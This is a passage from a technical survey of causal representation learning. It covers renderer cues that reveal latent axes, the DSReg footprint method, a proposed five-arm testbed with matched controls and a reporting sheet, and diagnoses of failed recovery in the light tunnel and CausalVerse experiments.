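*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) unifies this and several related conditions on the renderer. The conditions concern only the renderer, so they work for a broad range of latent distributions, and changing how the designer samples the latents may not remove the cue.

### Correlated latents and revealing variances

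Correlations between latent variables can lead a learner to recover the wrong ones. If position and brightness are correlated, a learner that assumes independence may learn their sum and difference instead. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models on data with correlated latents and found that the learned variables reflected the correlations. Weak supervision during training, or a few labels afterwards, could correct this.

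Researchers in causal discovery, who try to infer causal graphs from observed variables, found a similar problem with simulated data. Suppose each variable in a chain is the previous one plus independent noise of variance 1. The first three variables then have variances of 1, 2 and 3, so sorting them by variance gives the causal order. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that a simple method based on sorting by variance could compete with much more sophisticated algorithms on common benchmarks. Rescaling the variables to equal variance removed the method's advantage.

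A testbed latent with a larger variance tends to change the pixels more, which can help a VAE distinguish it from the other latents. The example in which position affects brightness avoids this cue because the rule z₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6ε gives brightness the same variance as position.

### Recovering the axes from footprints

LeJEPA recovers normally distributed latents only up to a rotation. When the latents all change at the same speed, no method that uses only their distribution can do better. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) finds the axes from the renderer instead.

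A latent's dependency footprint is the set of observed variables, such as pixels, that the latent affects in at least some scenes. More precisely, a variable is in the footprint if its derivative with respect to the latent is nonzero with positive probability. The main condition, Structural Diversity, is that no two latents have the same footprint. Footprints can overlap, and one can contain another.

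Suppose a lamp affects all 1,000 pixels of a picture and a disc's position affects 300 of them, so their footprints total 1,300 pixels. If a learner mixes the two latents by a 45-degree rotation, each learned variable affects all 1,000 pixels and the total rises to 2,000. DSReg therefore looks for the rotation with the smallest total.

The position and brightness of a single disc don't meet the condition, because both affect every pixel the disc can reach. The total would be 600 at every angle, so footprints can't separate position from brightness.

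The theorem also requires that the latents' effects on a pixel not cancel. If a pixel's value is z₁ + z₂, the rotated variable u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 has no effect on it, so rotation can make the footprints look smaller than they are. This happens when the renderer is linear. The condition rules it out by requiring the latents' effects on each pixel to vary enough between scenes that no fixed combination of them is always zero.

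Under these conditions, the smallest total gives every latent up to order and sign. The proof has four steps:

1. Because effects don't cancel, the footprint of a mixed variable is the union of the footprints of the latents in the mixture.
2. A rotation is invertible, so each learned variable can be paired with a different latent that it contains. Its footprint is at least as large as that latent's.
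3. The total is therefore never smaller than the total for the planted latents.
4. Suppose a mixture reaches the same total. Take the mixed latent whose footprint contains no other mixed latent's footprint, except possibly an identical one. The variable paired with it also contains some other latent, whose footprint must lie inside the first one's, so the two must be identical. Structural Diversity rules this out.

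In practice, DSReg needs a trained encoder but no decoder or labels. It first transforms the encoder's outputs so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. For each picture in a sample, it then uses regression on similar pictures to estimate how each pixel changes with each learned variable. Finally, it finds the rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute values of these effects, which is easier to optimise than a count of the nonzero effects.

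Zheng and colleagues tested the method on encoders trained from images with normal latents. The R² in the table measures how well a linear model predicts the true latents, so a rotation can't change it.

| Images | R² | MCC before DSReg | MCC after DSReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight coloured parts of varying intensity | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Eight objects, each moving in its own lane | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
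| Shapes3D with normal latents | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

On the first two sets, DSReg did almost as well as the best rotation that could be found using the true latents. It did much worse on dSprites (MCC ≈ 0.60), but there the encoder had linearly recovered only about half the latents' variance (R² ≈ 0.53). DSReg also improved recovery when some latents were correlated or had rare values during training.

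Simulations with an exact, known rotation isolated the source of the improvement. Three methods that used only the learned variables, including PCA and ICA, had an MCC of 0.62 to 0.64, no better than without any further rotation. DSReg reached 0.90. It fell short of 1 because the rotation with the smallest sum of absolute effects sometimes leaves the planted variables slightly mixed, even where minimizing the number of nonzero effects would find the planted axes.

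In other simulations with up to 128 latents, recovery was nearly perfect whenever the footprints differed, even by a single observed variable. Latents with identical footprints stayed mixed. Recovery also failed with an exactly linear renderer, but a nonlinear share of about 10% was enough to bring MCC to 0.9.

The success on Shapes3D can't be credited to footprints alone, because the sum of absolute effects also depends on how strongly each latent changes each pixel. Either way, the information that identified the axes came from the renderer. Giving all the latents normal steps and the same speed removes this information from the latent distribution, but a renderer in which the latents change different pixels can still reveal the axes.

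### Checking the environment for cues

The designer can use the renderer to calculate how each latent affects each pixel, so most of these cues are easy to check for before training.

| Cue | What to look for | How to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal directions | Latents change the pixels at right angles and by different amounts | Equalise the amounts |
| Preserved distances | Equal steps in any direction change the pixels equally | Distort the latents nonlinearly before rendering |
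| Separate parts | One object's effect on the pixels never depends on another object | Let objects overlap or cast shadows on each other |
| Footprints | Some pixels respond to one latent but never to another | Let every latent affect the same pixels |
| Variances | Variance rises from causes to effects | Rescale the latents to equal variance |

Weakening one cue can strengthen another. For example, if all the latents change the pixels in orthogonal directions and by equal amounts, a VAE is not biased toward the planted axes, but the renderer then preserves distances, which makes the latents linearly recoverable without the intended signal. The list also covers only known cues.

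### Rotating the renderer's inputs

A more general control is to keep the renderer's cues but separate them from the planted latents. This control is derived here from the definitions above, not taken from a published experiment.

Suppose the latents are standard normal and change over time in sparse steps. The picture is g(z) in the original environment and g(Rz) in the control, where R is a known rotation, such as the 45-degree change from z₁ and z₂ to u₁ and u₂. In the control, the renderer uses u₁ as the disc's position and u₂ as its brightness, but the steps still change z₁ and z₂ one at a time, so a step in z₁ alone both moves the disc and brightens it.

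Rotating standard normal latents doesn't change their distribution, so single pictures have the same distribution in both environments. A learner that relies only on single pictures will therefore find the renderer's inputs in both, and in the control those inputs are the rotated variables Rz. But g(Rz) is still a smooth invertible function of z, so the theorem on sparse steps still applies, and a learner that relies on the steps will find z in both environments.

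| What the learner relies on | Original: MCC with z | Control: MCC with z | Control: MCC with Rz |
|---|---|---|---|
| The renderer | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| The sparse steps | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

In the original environment, both learners score perfectly, so the designer can't tell them apart. With four latents and a rotation that mixes them all equally, the lower scores fall to 0.5, which makes the difference clearer.

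A real learner may use both cues. Because the cues agree in the original environment and conflict in the control, the learner's MCC with z may drop in the control even if the steps do help. The designer should therefore report its MCC with z and with Rz. A small complication with SlowVAE's sparse steps is that the first frame of each pair is exactly normal but the second isn't, so the distribution of single pictures matches exactly only for first frames.

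The same control works for pairs, labels and interventions, as long as the change to the renderer's inputs preserves the distribution of the latents. A plain rotation changes the distribution of uniform latents, so ICA could still find z from single pictures, and the designer would wrongly credit the planted structure. For uniform and other independent continuous latents, the designer can replace R with the four-step scrambling from the impossibility proof. Discrete latents, such as an object's shape, need a different control.

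A rotation also can't test linear recovery, because a linear mixture of Rz is a linear mixture of z. For normal latents, the designer can instead use the spiral map from Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero's experiment, which preserves the normal distribution but bends the axes. A learner that exploits a distance-preserving renderer will recover the bent variables linearly, whereas LeJEPA's theorem still predicts linear recovery of z.

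### Flaws or features of natural worlds

A cue from the renderer spoils a test of whether transitions are enough to identify the latents. But removing the cue could make the environment less realistic, which matters when testing whether learners would find the same variables in nature. Physical causes often act locally, and a learner that uses this locality is relying on a real regularity.

It is unclear how many of these cues natural data contain. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real images have the local alignment that VAEs exploit. Zheng and colleagues suggest that real-world latents might not have identical footprints. But a footprint includes every pixel that a latent ever affects, so two objects that can both move anywhere in the picture have identical footprints. The objects in the DSReg experiment had different footprints because each stayed in its own lane. In videos with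 moving objects and a moving camera, most footprints might cover the whole image. The objects would still affect different pixels at any given moment, which could help a learner, but the theorem doesn't use this.

A cue that only picks out axes within a group matters less for the theory of natural latents, because the theory predicts the group and not the individual variables. The control becomes informative if R mixes content with style. Suppose two views share the content and have independent styles, so that the content is a natural latent. The content is still a natural latent when the pictures are drawn from g(Rz), because the latents are unchanged and each picture still determines them. The theory therefore predicts that learners will return the planted content even though the renderer now combines it with style. If they return the renderer's inputs instead, their agreement in the original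 environment came from the renderer.

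## Building a testbed whose structure can be switched on and off

Rotating the renderer's inputs shows whether a learner relies on the renderer, but not how much the planted structure adds, because the structure is present in both environments. To measure the structure's contribution, the designer needs an otherwise identical environment without it.

This section proposes a layout derived from the theorems above. It is not a published protocol, but parts of it have precedents. In *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026), an AI agent writes a data generator that can produce datasets with or without a known effect, and the pipeline checks whether an analysis recovers the effect. The scenes by Chen and colleagues let researchers configure the labels, time dependence and interventions.

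### Seven decisions in order

Each decision limits the ones after it:

1. Fix the target, the grade of recovery that counts as success, and the score.
2. Choose the latents, their distributions and any dependence between them.
3. Choose the mixing function.
4. Choose one structure to expose, such as pairs or labels. With two, a good score doesn't reveal which one the learner used.
5. Build a matched version without that structure, in which single observations have the same distribution.
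6. Decide what the learner sees and what only the evaluator sees.
7. Write down, before training, the grade of recovery expected from each learner in each version.

The worked example has four independent standard normal latents, z₁ to z₄. The goal is to recover each latent separately, so MCC is the main score, with linear R² alongside it. The example wouldn't suit a test of natural latents, because any of the four can change between views and no variable can be computed exactly from either view. For that test, the designer would keep at least one latent fixed in every pair.

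A poor choice of mixing function can spoil the control. A random neural network with ReLU units is convenient, but it is piecewise affine, meaning it is made of flat pieces joined together. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) proved in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* that if such a function is invertible and the latents are standard normal, unpaired observations determine the latents up to a rotation. This holds for learners whose decoder is also piecewise affine, as many are. The version without pairs would then already allow linear recovery.

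The spiral map of Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero is a better starting point. They set the rotation angle to π times the distance from the origin, and by direct calculation, a linear regression on the output then explains only about 1% of the latents' variance. Another of their maps turns (z₁, z₂) into (z₁ + sin(1.5z₂), z₂), so z₂ appears unchanged in the output.

For four latents, the designer can apply the spiral to (z₁, z₂) and to (z₃, z₄), mix all four outputs with a fixed rotation, and then apply the spiral again to two pairs of outputs. Without the second round, the effect of changing z₁ would never depend on z₃, and this independence is the separate-parts cue. Like the single spiral, the whole sequence preserves the standard normal distribution.

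The learner sees the observations, their pairing and, in some versions, a label. The evaluator also has the latents, but should use them only for the final scores. *Composable Causality* (2026), a toolkit for generating time series with known causes, chose its methods' settings by comparing their results with the true causal graph and acknowledges that this makes the scores optimistic. The order of the data can also leak information. If the sampler changes latents 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a fixed cycle, a pair's position in the file reveals which latent changed.

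Automatic checks can catch simpler mistakes. *CausalArena* (2026), a benchmark for methods that infer causal graphs, checks its synthetic configurations before release for problems such as bad numerical ranges and degenerate variables. A testbed should also check that its versions match in everything that is supposed to stay the same.

### Five versions of one environment

The example has five versions, or arms, which all use the same mixing function.

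| Arm | What the learner gets |
|---|---|
| 1. Unpaired | Observations with no related partner |
| 2. Drift | Pairs in which every latent follows z′ = 0.75z + √(1 − 0.75²) · noise |
| 3. Redraw | Pairs in which one latent, chosen at random, gets a new standard normal value |
| 4. Labelled redraw | The redraw pairs, plus the number of the latent that changed |
| 5. Shuffled labels | The redraw pairs, with the labels shuffled among them |

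In the redraw arm, each latent keeps its value in three out of four pairs and gets an unrelated value in the rest. Its correlation between views is therefore 0.75, as in the drift arm. Single observations have the same distribution in all five arms, so any cue in them is equally available in every arm. Drift moves the latents equally in all directions, while a redraw moves them along one true axis.

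For learners that only accept pairs, the designer can create the unpaired arm by shuffling the second observations of the drift arm, which keeps the amount of data the same.

Each comparison between arms answers a different question:

- Unpaired against drift shows whether related views help the learner at all. The score to watch is R².
- Drift against redraw shows whether the learner uses the direction of change. The score to watch is MCC.
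- Redraw against labelled redraw shows whether it helps to be told which latent changed.
- Labelled redraw against shuffled labels shows whether the learner used the content of the labels. An improvement that survives shuffling must come from something else, such as the larger network that takes the label as an input.

Four arbitrary symbols would work as well for labels as the latents' true numbers, by the equivalence that Ng, Xie and colleagues point out for shared targets.

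### Why the learner matters as much as the data

Rotating the learned variables doesn't change LeJEPA's loss, so LeJEPA can't identify the planted axes even in the redraw arm. The table compares drift with redraw. The "equal mixture" is the rotation in which every learned variable is a sum of all four latents, each weighted by ½ or −½.

| Quantity | Drift | Redraw |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared change, any rotation | 2 | 2 |
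| Average sum of absolute changes, planted latents | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Average sum of absolute changes, equal mixture | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| Correlation between views of z₁ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between views of z₁² | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between views of z₁z₂ | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The correlation of z₁² matters because LeJEPA's guarantee depends on nonlinear functions of the latents being less correlated across a pair than linear ones. This is true under drift. Under redraws, however, z₁ stays the same in three quarters of pairs and is redrawn independently in the rest, so every function of z₁ alone, including its square and cube, has a correlation of 0.75. The loss then penalises only functions that combine several latents, such as z₁z₂, which changes when either latent does.

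*Sharp Hypercontractivity for Global Functions* (2023) defines a noise operator closely related to the redraw step. It independently keeps each coordinate with probability ρ and otherwise redraws it. *Hypercontractivity for global functions and sharp thresholds* (2019) describes how any function splits into parts that each involve a particular set of coordinates, and how the operator multiplies a part involving m coordinates by ρ to the power m. This factor does not depend on how curved the function is within any one coordinate. When the sampler redraws exactly one latent out of four, the factor is 1 − m/4 instead.

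What happens next depends on how the learner prevents its outputs from collapsing to a constant. VICReg, another of the objectives that Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero tested, controls only the outputs' variances and covariances. In the redraw arm, a learner of this kind could return standardised versions of

z₁, z₁², z₂ and z₂².

These four outputs are uncorrelated and have an average squared change of 2, the same as the planted latents, but they contain no information about z₃ or z₄. Under drift, their loss is 2.75, so the learner would reject them.

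LeJEPA's stricter constraint rules them out, because z₁² isn't normal. If every output is exactly normal and the encoder is smooth, linear recovery still follows in the redraw arm. At the optimum, each output is a sum of functions of single latents. Harald Cramér proved that a sum of independent parts is normal only if each part is normal or constant. A smooth function of a normal variable is, in turn, normal only if it is linear. In the redraw arm, though, only the normality constraint keeps the encoder linear, whereas under drift the alignment loss does so too. Since training enforces normality only approximately, linear recovery may be less reliable with redraws.

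Suppose the learner keeps the normal outputs but minimises how many of them change. Each output depends on at least one latent, so in the redraw arm it changes in at least a quarter of the pairs. The average number of changed outputs is therefore at least 1, and it equals 1 only if each output depends on a single latent. Because the outputs must also be independent, they must depend on four different latents, which gives componentwise recovery. Under drift, all four outputs always change, whatever the encoder, so minimising the count does not favour even a linear encoder.

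A count is hard to optimise directly, so a practical learner would use a substitute such as the sum of absolute changes. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio's learner instead uses a guess of how each shift moves its variables. If each true shift changes one latent but the guesses are allowed to change two, the learner recovers only blocks of two latents, even though the data are the same. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) proves that a contrastive learner can also find the axes if it uses a distance such as the sum of absolute differences and the steps in the data follow the same distance. That theorem assumes uniformly distributed latents, so testing it would require a separate set of arms.

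Labels can make even a squared loss sensitive to the axes. Suppose the learner ignores changes in the output whose number matches the label and penalises squared changes in the other three. With correct labels, the planted latents have a loss of 0 and the equal mixture has a loss of 1.5. With shuffled labels, the loss is 1.5 for every rotation, so this learner can do no better than LeJEPA in the redraw arm. The results of Shu and colleagues also guarantee componentwise recovery from correctly labelled redraws for generative models that fit the data perfectly.

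These are the predictions to record before training:

| Arm | LeJEPA | VICReg | Counts changed outputs | Uses the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee | – |
| Drift | Linear | Linear | No guarantee | – |
| Redraw | Linear | No guarantee | Each latent | – |
| Labelled redraw | Linear | No guarantee | Each latent | Each latent |
| Shuffled labels | Linear | No guarantee | Each latent | Linear |

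"Linear" means R² should be close to 1 while MCC varies between training runs, because each run can end at a different rotation. The designer can draw 1,000 random rotations to estimate the range of MCC to expect. If LeJEPA's MCC is close to 1 in every run of the drift arm, the axes came from a cue or from a bias in training.

The designer can also check whether information about the axes is present but unused. In the redraw arm, the changes in a linearly recovered representation all lie along four lines, one for each latent. If the changes in LeJEPA's outputs lie along such lines but its MCC is low, the data contain the axes and the training objective did not use them.

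### Extending the layout to environments and interventions

When the structure is an environment label, the basic control is to pool the environments and remove the label. Suppose all four latents have variance 1 in one environment, and a different latent has variance 4 in each of four other environments. These five environments are enough for time-contrastive learning followed by linear ICA if the labels are available, but without them the latents are unidentified under a general smooth mixing function.

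A ReLU network would spoil this control too. If two environments have latent variances (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 3, 4), the theorem of Kivva and colleagues implies that the pooled data determine every latent up to order, scale and offset. It applies because the latents are independent within each environment and the four variance ratios all differ. It requires neither environment labels nor the number of environments. The theorem no longer holds when the mixing function can be arbitrary, so the double spiral is safer here as well.

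Another control keeps the labels but multiplies all four variances by the same factor. As in the day and night example, this gives no information about the axes.

The control for interventions is to change several latents together. In the paired example, the sampler could redraw z₁ and z₂ in a quarter of the pairs, z₃ and z₄ in another quarter, and nothing in the rest. Each latent still has a correlation of 0.75, and the average squared change is still 2, but the counting learner should recover only two blocks, (z₁, z₂) and (z₃, z₄).

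Unpaired intervention data need a different sampler. If the latents are independent, redrawing one from its usual distribution leaves the dataset's distribution unchanged, so the intervention has to draw it from a new distribution. For linear mixing, the designer can then check the intervention targets with a condition from Varici and colleagues. The condition uses a table with a row for each latent and a column for each intervention, with 1 where the intervention changes the latent and 0 elsewhere. The rows must be linearly independent. If two latents are only ever changed together, their rows are identical and the targets fail the condition.

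Other designs fail less obviously. If the interventions change latents {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}, each latent has a different row, but the rows for latents 1 and 3 have the same sum as those for 2 and 4. Replacing {4, 1} with {1, 3} removes this dependence. Yet Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio use the original four sets as an example of a design that separates every latent, given paired observations and enough different shifts within each set. A set of interventions that works for paired data may therefore not meet the conditions for unpaired data.

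### Varying strength, seeds and data

The structure can also be partly on. The sampler can take a share s of its pairs from the redraw arm and the rest from the drift arm, which leaves single observations and the correlation of 0.75 unchanged. In theory, the counting learner can find the axes whenever s is above zero, but the signal may be too weak in practice when s is small. At s = 0.1, the sum of absolute changes is only 5% smaller for the planted latents than for the equal mixture. If a learner's MCC stays the same from s = 0 to s = 1, the learner isn't using the redraws.

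The designer should repeat every arm with new training seeds and newly generated data. *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption* (Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) shows how much both can matter. It re-examines RealCause, a popular tool that fits a generative model to real data to create benchmarks with known treatment effects. RealCause's published error on one benchmark was 0.17, for a true effect of 4.02. With 20 seeds on the same data, the mean error was 0.38. With one seed and 100 versions of the data, the mean error was 0.95 and the worst was 9.45.

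In the five-arm example, each repeat should have its own mixing function, latents and initial network weights, shared by all the arms. Calculating the difference between arms within each repeat then removes much of the variation unrelated to the structure.

A score can be low because there are too few samples or because the data identify the latents only up to a rotation. More data should help only in the first case, so running each arm with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs would show which it is. In the simulations by Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, which used 10,000 scenes, one random shift per scene was enough for 6 or 10 latents but not for 20. Applying every shift to every scene removed the shortfall, so it came from too little data.

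Larger datasets are often more varied, and Reizinger and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether size or variety improves results. A testbed can vary the two separately, for example by adding more scenes or more redraws of the same scenes.

Held-out combinations test whether the encoder works on combinations of latent values absent from training. The designer could remove every training observation in which z₁ and z₂ are both above 1, and score those cases separately. This removes about 2.5% of the observations and gives z₁ and z₂ a correlation of about −0.06, so they are no longer quite independent. The designer should therefore apply the same cut to every arm and use the uncut data for the main comparison.

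### A reporting sheet

Poinsot and colleagues ask researchers to state five things about any synthetic experiment: the set of causal models, the questions asked of them, the training data, the algorithm that generates all three, and the distribution of examples it produces. They say researchers too often leave out the last two. A random generator can happen to produce mostly easy cases, which inflates the average result.

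A sheet for a testbed needs some further entries, shown here for the redraw arm.

| Entry | Redraw arm |
|---|---|
| Target and grade | z₁ to z₄, each separately |
| Scores | MCC by rank correlation, linear R², on 10,000 fresh observations |
| Latents | Four independent standard normals |
| Mixing function | Spiral, rotation, spiral; a new rotation in each repeat |
| Structure and strength | One latent redrawn per pair; s = 1 |
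| Matched control | Drift arm, with the same single observations and correlations |
| Learner sees | Observations and pairing |
| Only the evaluator sees | Latents, and which one changed |
| Choice of settings | Training loss on held-out pairs, without the true latents |
| Prediction | Counting learner: each latent. LeJEPA: linear |
| Basis for prediction | Derived for unlimited data and perfect training |
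| Repeats and sizes | 20 repeats; 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs |
| Known cues | Results of the renderer checks and the rotated-input control |

The scores need their own entry because Joshi and colleagues show that each is valid only for certain kinds of data and encoder. The basis for the prediction also affects how to read the result. *Composable Causality* marks some of its configurations as "identifiability-unknown" and treats good performance on them as evidence of robustness, not of identifiability. A testbed should do the same for any arm that no proof covers.

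### Is the test circular?

An obvious objection is that the test is circular, because the designer plants changes along the axes and then trains a learner built to look for such changes. Poinsot and colleagues describe a more general problem, which is that researchers tend to design synthetic data that suit their own methods and can include only features they already know how to model. *Composable Causality* adds that the mechanisms in a generator tend to resemble whichever models are popular at the time.

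The objection is correct if the only result is that the counting learner succeeds in the redraw arm, since that shows little more than that the code works. But the layout also predicts failures, some of them not obvious. The counting learner should do worse than LeJEPA under drift. VICReg should match LeJEPA under drift but may lose whole latents under redraws. The learner that uses labels should lose the axes when the labels are shuffled. A cue in the mixing function or a leak in the data would probably break at least one of these predictions, so the full pattern is much harder to get by accident than one high score.

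Some of the predicted failures are less certain than others. "No guarantee" means that other solutions fit equally well, but training may still favour the planted one. Poinsot and colleagues saw a similar preference in CausalNF, a neural network method for estimating what would have happened under different circumstances. They trained it on two causal models that produce identical data but imply different answers. It consistently favoured the same model and made large errors whenever the other was true. Had they tested it only on the favoured model, it would have appeared to solve a problem that can't be solved from the data alone. In the drift arm, the rotated-input control guards against this mistake.

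Poinsot and colleagues also recommend testing methods where their assumptions fail, and adding one complication at a time. In the example, the designer could let the latents depend on one another, then add noise to the observations, then replace the spirals with rendered pictures. Nobody builds a learner to suit all of these changes, so the results depend less on the designer's choices. A second generator, written by someone who doesn't know which learners will be tested, would reduce that dependence further.

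If several learners agree on the planted latents in the redraw arm and disagree under drift, then changes along the axes are enough to produce agreement. But this would not show that nature changes one variable at a time. To apply the result to the natural abstraction hypothesis, someone would still have to measure how often real data contain such changes, as Klindt, Schott and colleagues did for the movement of objects in video.

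## Finding out why recovery fails

Suppose the counting learner has an MCC of only 0.4 in the redraw arm, where in theory it can recover all four latents. A latent might not be visible in the pictures, the code might contain a bug, the observations might be too noisy, or training might have got stuck. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the score alone doesn't show which one it is. Four questions narrow down the cause, starting with the one that takes the least work to answer.

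| Question | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Can a supervised encoder read the latents? | The observations hide some latents, or the encoder or training set is too small | The information is there, and the encoder can extract it |
| Does the method work on its authors' own data? | The code or a setting is wrong, or the published result doesn't reproduce | The implementation works in at least one case |
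| Does it work on noiseless simulated observations of the same latents? | Noise is not the only problem | The latents and the planted structure are adequate, so the real observations are the likely cause |
| Does it work when the planted structure is stronger? | The learner's model or its training is at fault | The original structure was too weak |

### Telling a wrong model from failed optimisation

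Recovery can fail because the learner's model is wrong, meaning that the data break one of its assumptions and the best-fitting solution may not be the planted latents. It can also fail because of optimisation, when the planted latents would fit best but training doesn't find them.

Measurement noise can lead a learner to the wrong model if it assumes noiseless observations. In the lamp example, brightness is z₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6ε, where z₁ is the disc's position. Suppose an intervention shifts the average position by 1. The log ratio between the densities of the intervention samples and the ordinary samples is z₁ − ½, which involves only position because position has no causes. Now suppose the learner has only the measurements x₁ of position and x₂ of brightness, each with independent normal noise of variance 0.25. The log ratio becomes 0.66x₁ + 0.22x₂ plus a constant. A learner that assumes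 noiseless observations will treat the second term as a causal link from brightness to position, or mix some brightness into its position variable. More samples won't help, because they only make the estimate of the second term more precise.

To test for failed optimisation, the designer can take an encoder trained on the true latents, rescale its outputs to the form the unsupervised objective expects, and compute that objective on held-out data. If the learner has other parts, such as a decoder, the designer first trains them with the encoder fixed. There are three possible results:

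- The supervised encoder has a lower loss than the unsupervised one. A better solution existed, and training missed it.
- The supervised encoder has a higher loss. The objective prefers other variables, so the model is probably wrong.
- The losses are equal. The learner can't tell the planted latents from the alternative it found, so the structure is missing or the objective doesn't use it.

### A light tunnel with five known inputs

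In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) use a real optical experiment to investigate the first three questions. Their light tunnel is a long chamber with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarisers, a camera and several sensors. A computer sets the five planted latents: the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs, and the polariser angles θ₁ and θ₂. The researchers choose how to sample these latents, so any causal links between them are synthetic, but the mixing function comes from the tunnel's real physics.

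It is also fairly simple. Pixel values rise almost linearly with the LED settings until the camera overexposes, and the polarisers, set at angles θ₁ and θ₂, multiply the light's intensity by cos²(θ₁ − θ₂). This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, so settings of (10°, 40°) and (20°, 50°) dim the light equally. Information about each angle must come from subtler effects, such as reflections from the polarisers' frames.

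The images do contain this information, since a small supervised network predicted the five inputs from them with an R² of 0.976 on one dataset and 0.914 on the other. To rule out bugs, the researchers used the original code where they could, got help from the people who wrote it, and ran preliminary tests on data like those in the original papers. For the third question, they generated noiseless observations from the same inputs, using formulas in place of the sensors and a small neural network in place of the camera.

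| Method | What the learner gets | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, by Buchholz and colleagues | Ordinary images, and one set of images per intervention | MCC 0.285 | MCC 0.891 |
| Multi-view, by Yao and colleagues | Images and three groups of sensor readings | Colours found, angles not | About the same |
| CITRIS | A sequence of images, and which input was reset at each step | Diagonal R² 0.092 | Diagonal R² 0.120 |

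**The contrastive method.** The researchers sampled the inputs from a linear causal model with Gaussian noise, shifted the mean of one input in each intervention, and took 10,000 images per dataset. On simulated images, the learned causal graph had 2 errors, counting a reversed link as two. On real images, it had 7.6 errors on average, and the five training runs produced very different graphs. The score stayed between 0.18 and 0.36 across 54 combinations of training settings.

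The high score on simulated images shows that the inputs and interventions were adequate, so the failure must come from the real images. Gamella and colleagues blame noise, because the method assumes that the same inputs always give the same image. In the tunnel, the LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second and the camera adds its own noise. The relative strength of both effects depends on the polarisers.

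They suggest that noise may make the interventions too hard to detect, which would be a shortage of data rather than a wrong model. A designer could distinguish the two by adding noise to the simulated images and varying the number of images. If more images restore the score, the method lacked data; otherwise its model is wrong, as in the disc example. Adding noise would also test whether noise is the cause, since the simulator smooths out some of the fine reflections as well as removing the noise.

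The images depend on all five inputs, one group of sensors depends only on the colours, and two further sensors each measure one polariser angle. The multi-view method should recover the three colours from the images and the colour sensors. In the hyperparameter search, typical R² values were about 0.80 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue. The paper's abstract is therefore too sweeping about these colours when it says that all three methods fail to recover the inputs.

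The method should recover an angle from the images and one sensor that measures it, but R² was mostly between 0.2 and 0.5. This score is an average over two encoders, one for each view. The sensor reading is almost a linear function of the angle, so a sensor encoder that copied its input would have brought the average to about 0.5 even if the image encoder had learned nothing. Most of the averages are lower, so the sensor encoder usually lost part of the angle too.

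This looks like failed optimisation. Removing the noise made little difference. When the researchers trained the same image encoder with labels, it predicted the angles with an R² of 0.993, and the sensor encoders reached 0.998. If the errors of these supervised encoders are independent, their outputs have a correlation above 0.99. So the architecture allowed a solution in which the views agreed almost perfectly, but unsupervised training did not find it. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the image encoder learned the easily visible colours but not the faint trace of the angles.

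**CITRIS** assigns a group of learned variables to each input. The diagonal R² measures how well each group predicts its own input, and should be close to 1. The highest R² between a group and any other input should be close to 0, but it was 0.62 on real data and 0.64 on simulated data. These scores come from a separate sample with independent inputs, so correlation between the inputs can't explain them. However, the hyperparameter search gives 0.19 for the diagonal and 0.21 for the highest other value at what appear to be the same settings. The diagonal is far too low in both cases, but the 0.62 may not be reliable.

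Noise isn't the main cause here either, because CITRIS did almost as badly on simulated data. Doubling the training time, matching the number of learned variables to the number of inputs, and fixing in advance which variables belonged to which input didn't help. Gamella and colleagues couldn't find the cause, but they suggest a simpler test with only the three colours. That test would also remove a possible problem with the polariser angles, which ranged from −90° to 90° in this dataset. Turning a polariser by 180° doesn't change its effect on the light, so the two ends of the range look nearly the same.

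### CausalVerse and its list of latents

Chen and colleagues built CausalVerse to test such methods on more realistic images. It has 24 rendered scenes: people in four indoor settings, ten physical processes, five robot settings, and traffic in five towns. Each scene has 3 to 129 latents.

They first tested four unsupervised methods on images of three physical processes, without adjusting the scenes to meet the methods' assumptions. The methods were Sufficient Change, a label-based method by Kong and colleagues; the contrastive method from the light tunnel; the multi-view content-and-style method by von Kügelgen and colleagues; and Mechanism Sparsity, by Lachapelle and colleagues. The first three score columns give MCC, and the last row is a calculation explained below.

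| Method | Ball on the Slope | Cylinder Spring | Light Refraction | Average MCC | Average R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multi-view | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| *Each independent latent once* | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

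Chen and colleagues conclude from the low MCC values that these methods are still far from recovering single latents in practice. But part of the gap may arise because some of the listed latents depend on others. In Ball on the Slope, a ball rolls across a table and up a slope. The seven latents are the ball's starting speed, its roughness, the angle of the slope, two friction coefficients, the speed at the foot of the slope and the distance travelled. Only the starting speed, the roughness and the angle vary freely. Both friction coefficients are proportional to the roughness, and the other two latents follow from the laws of motion.

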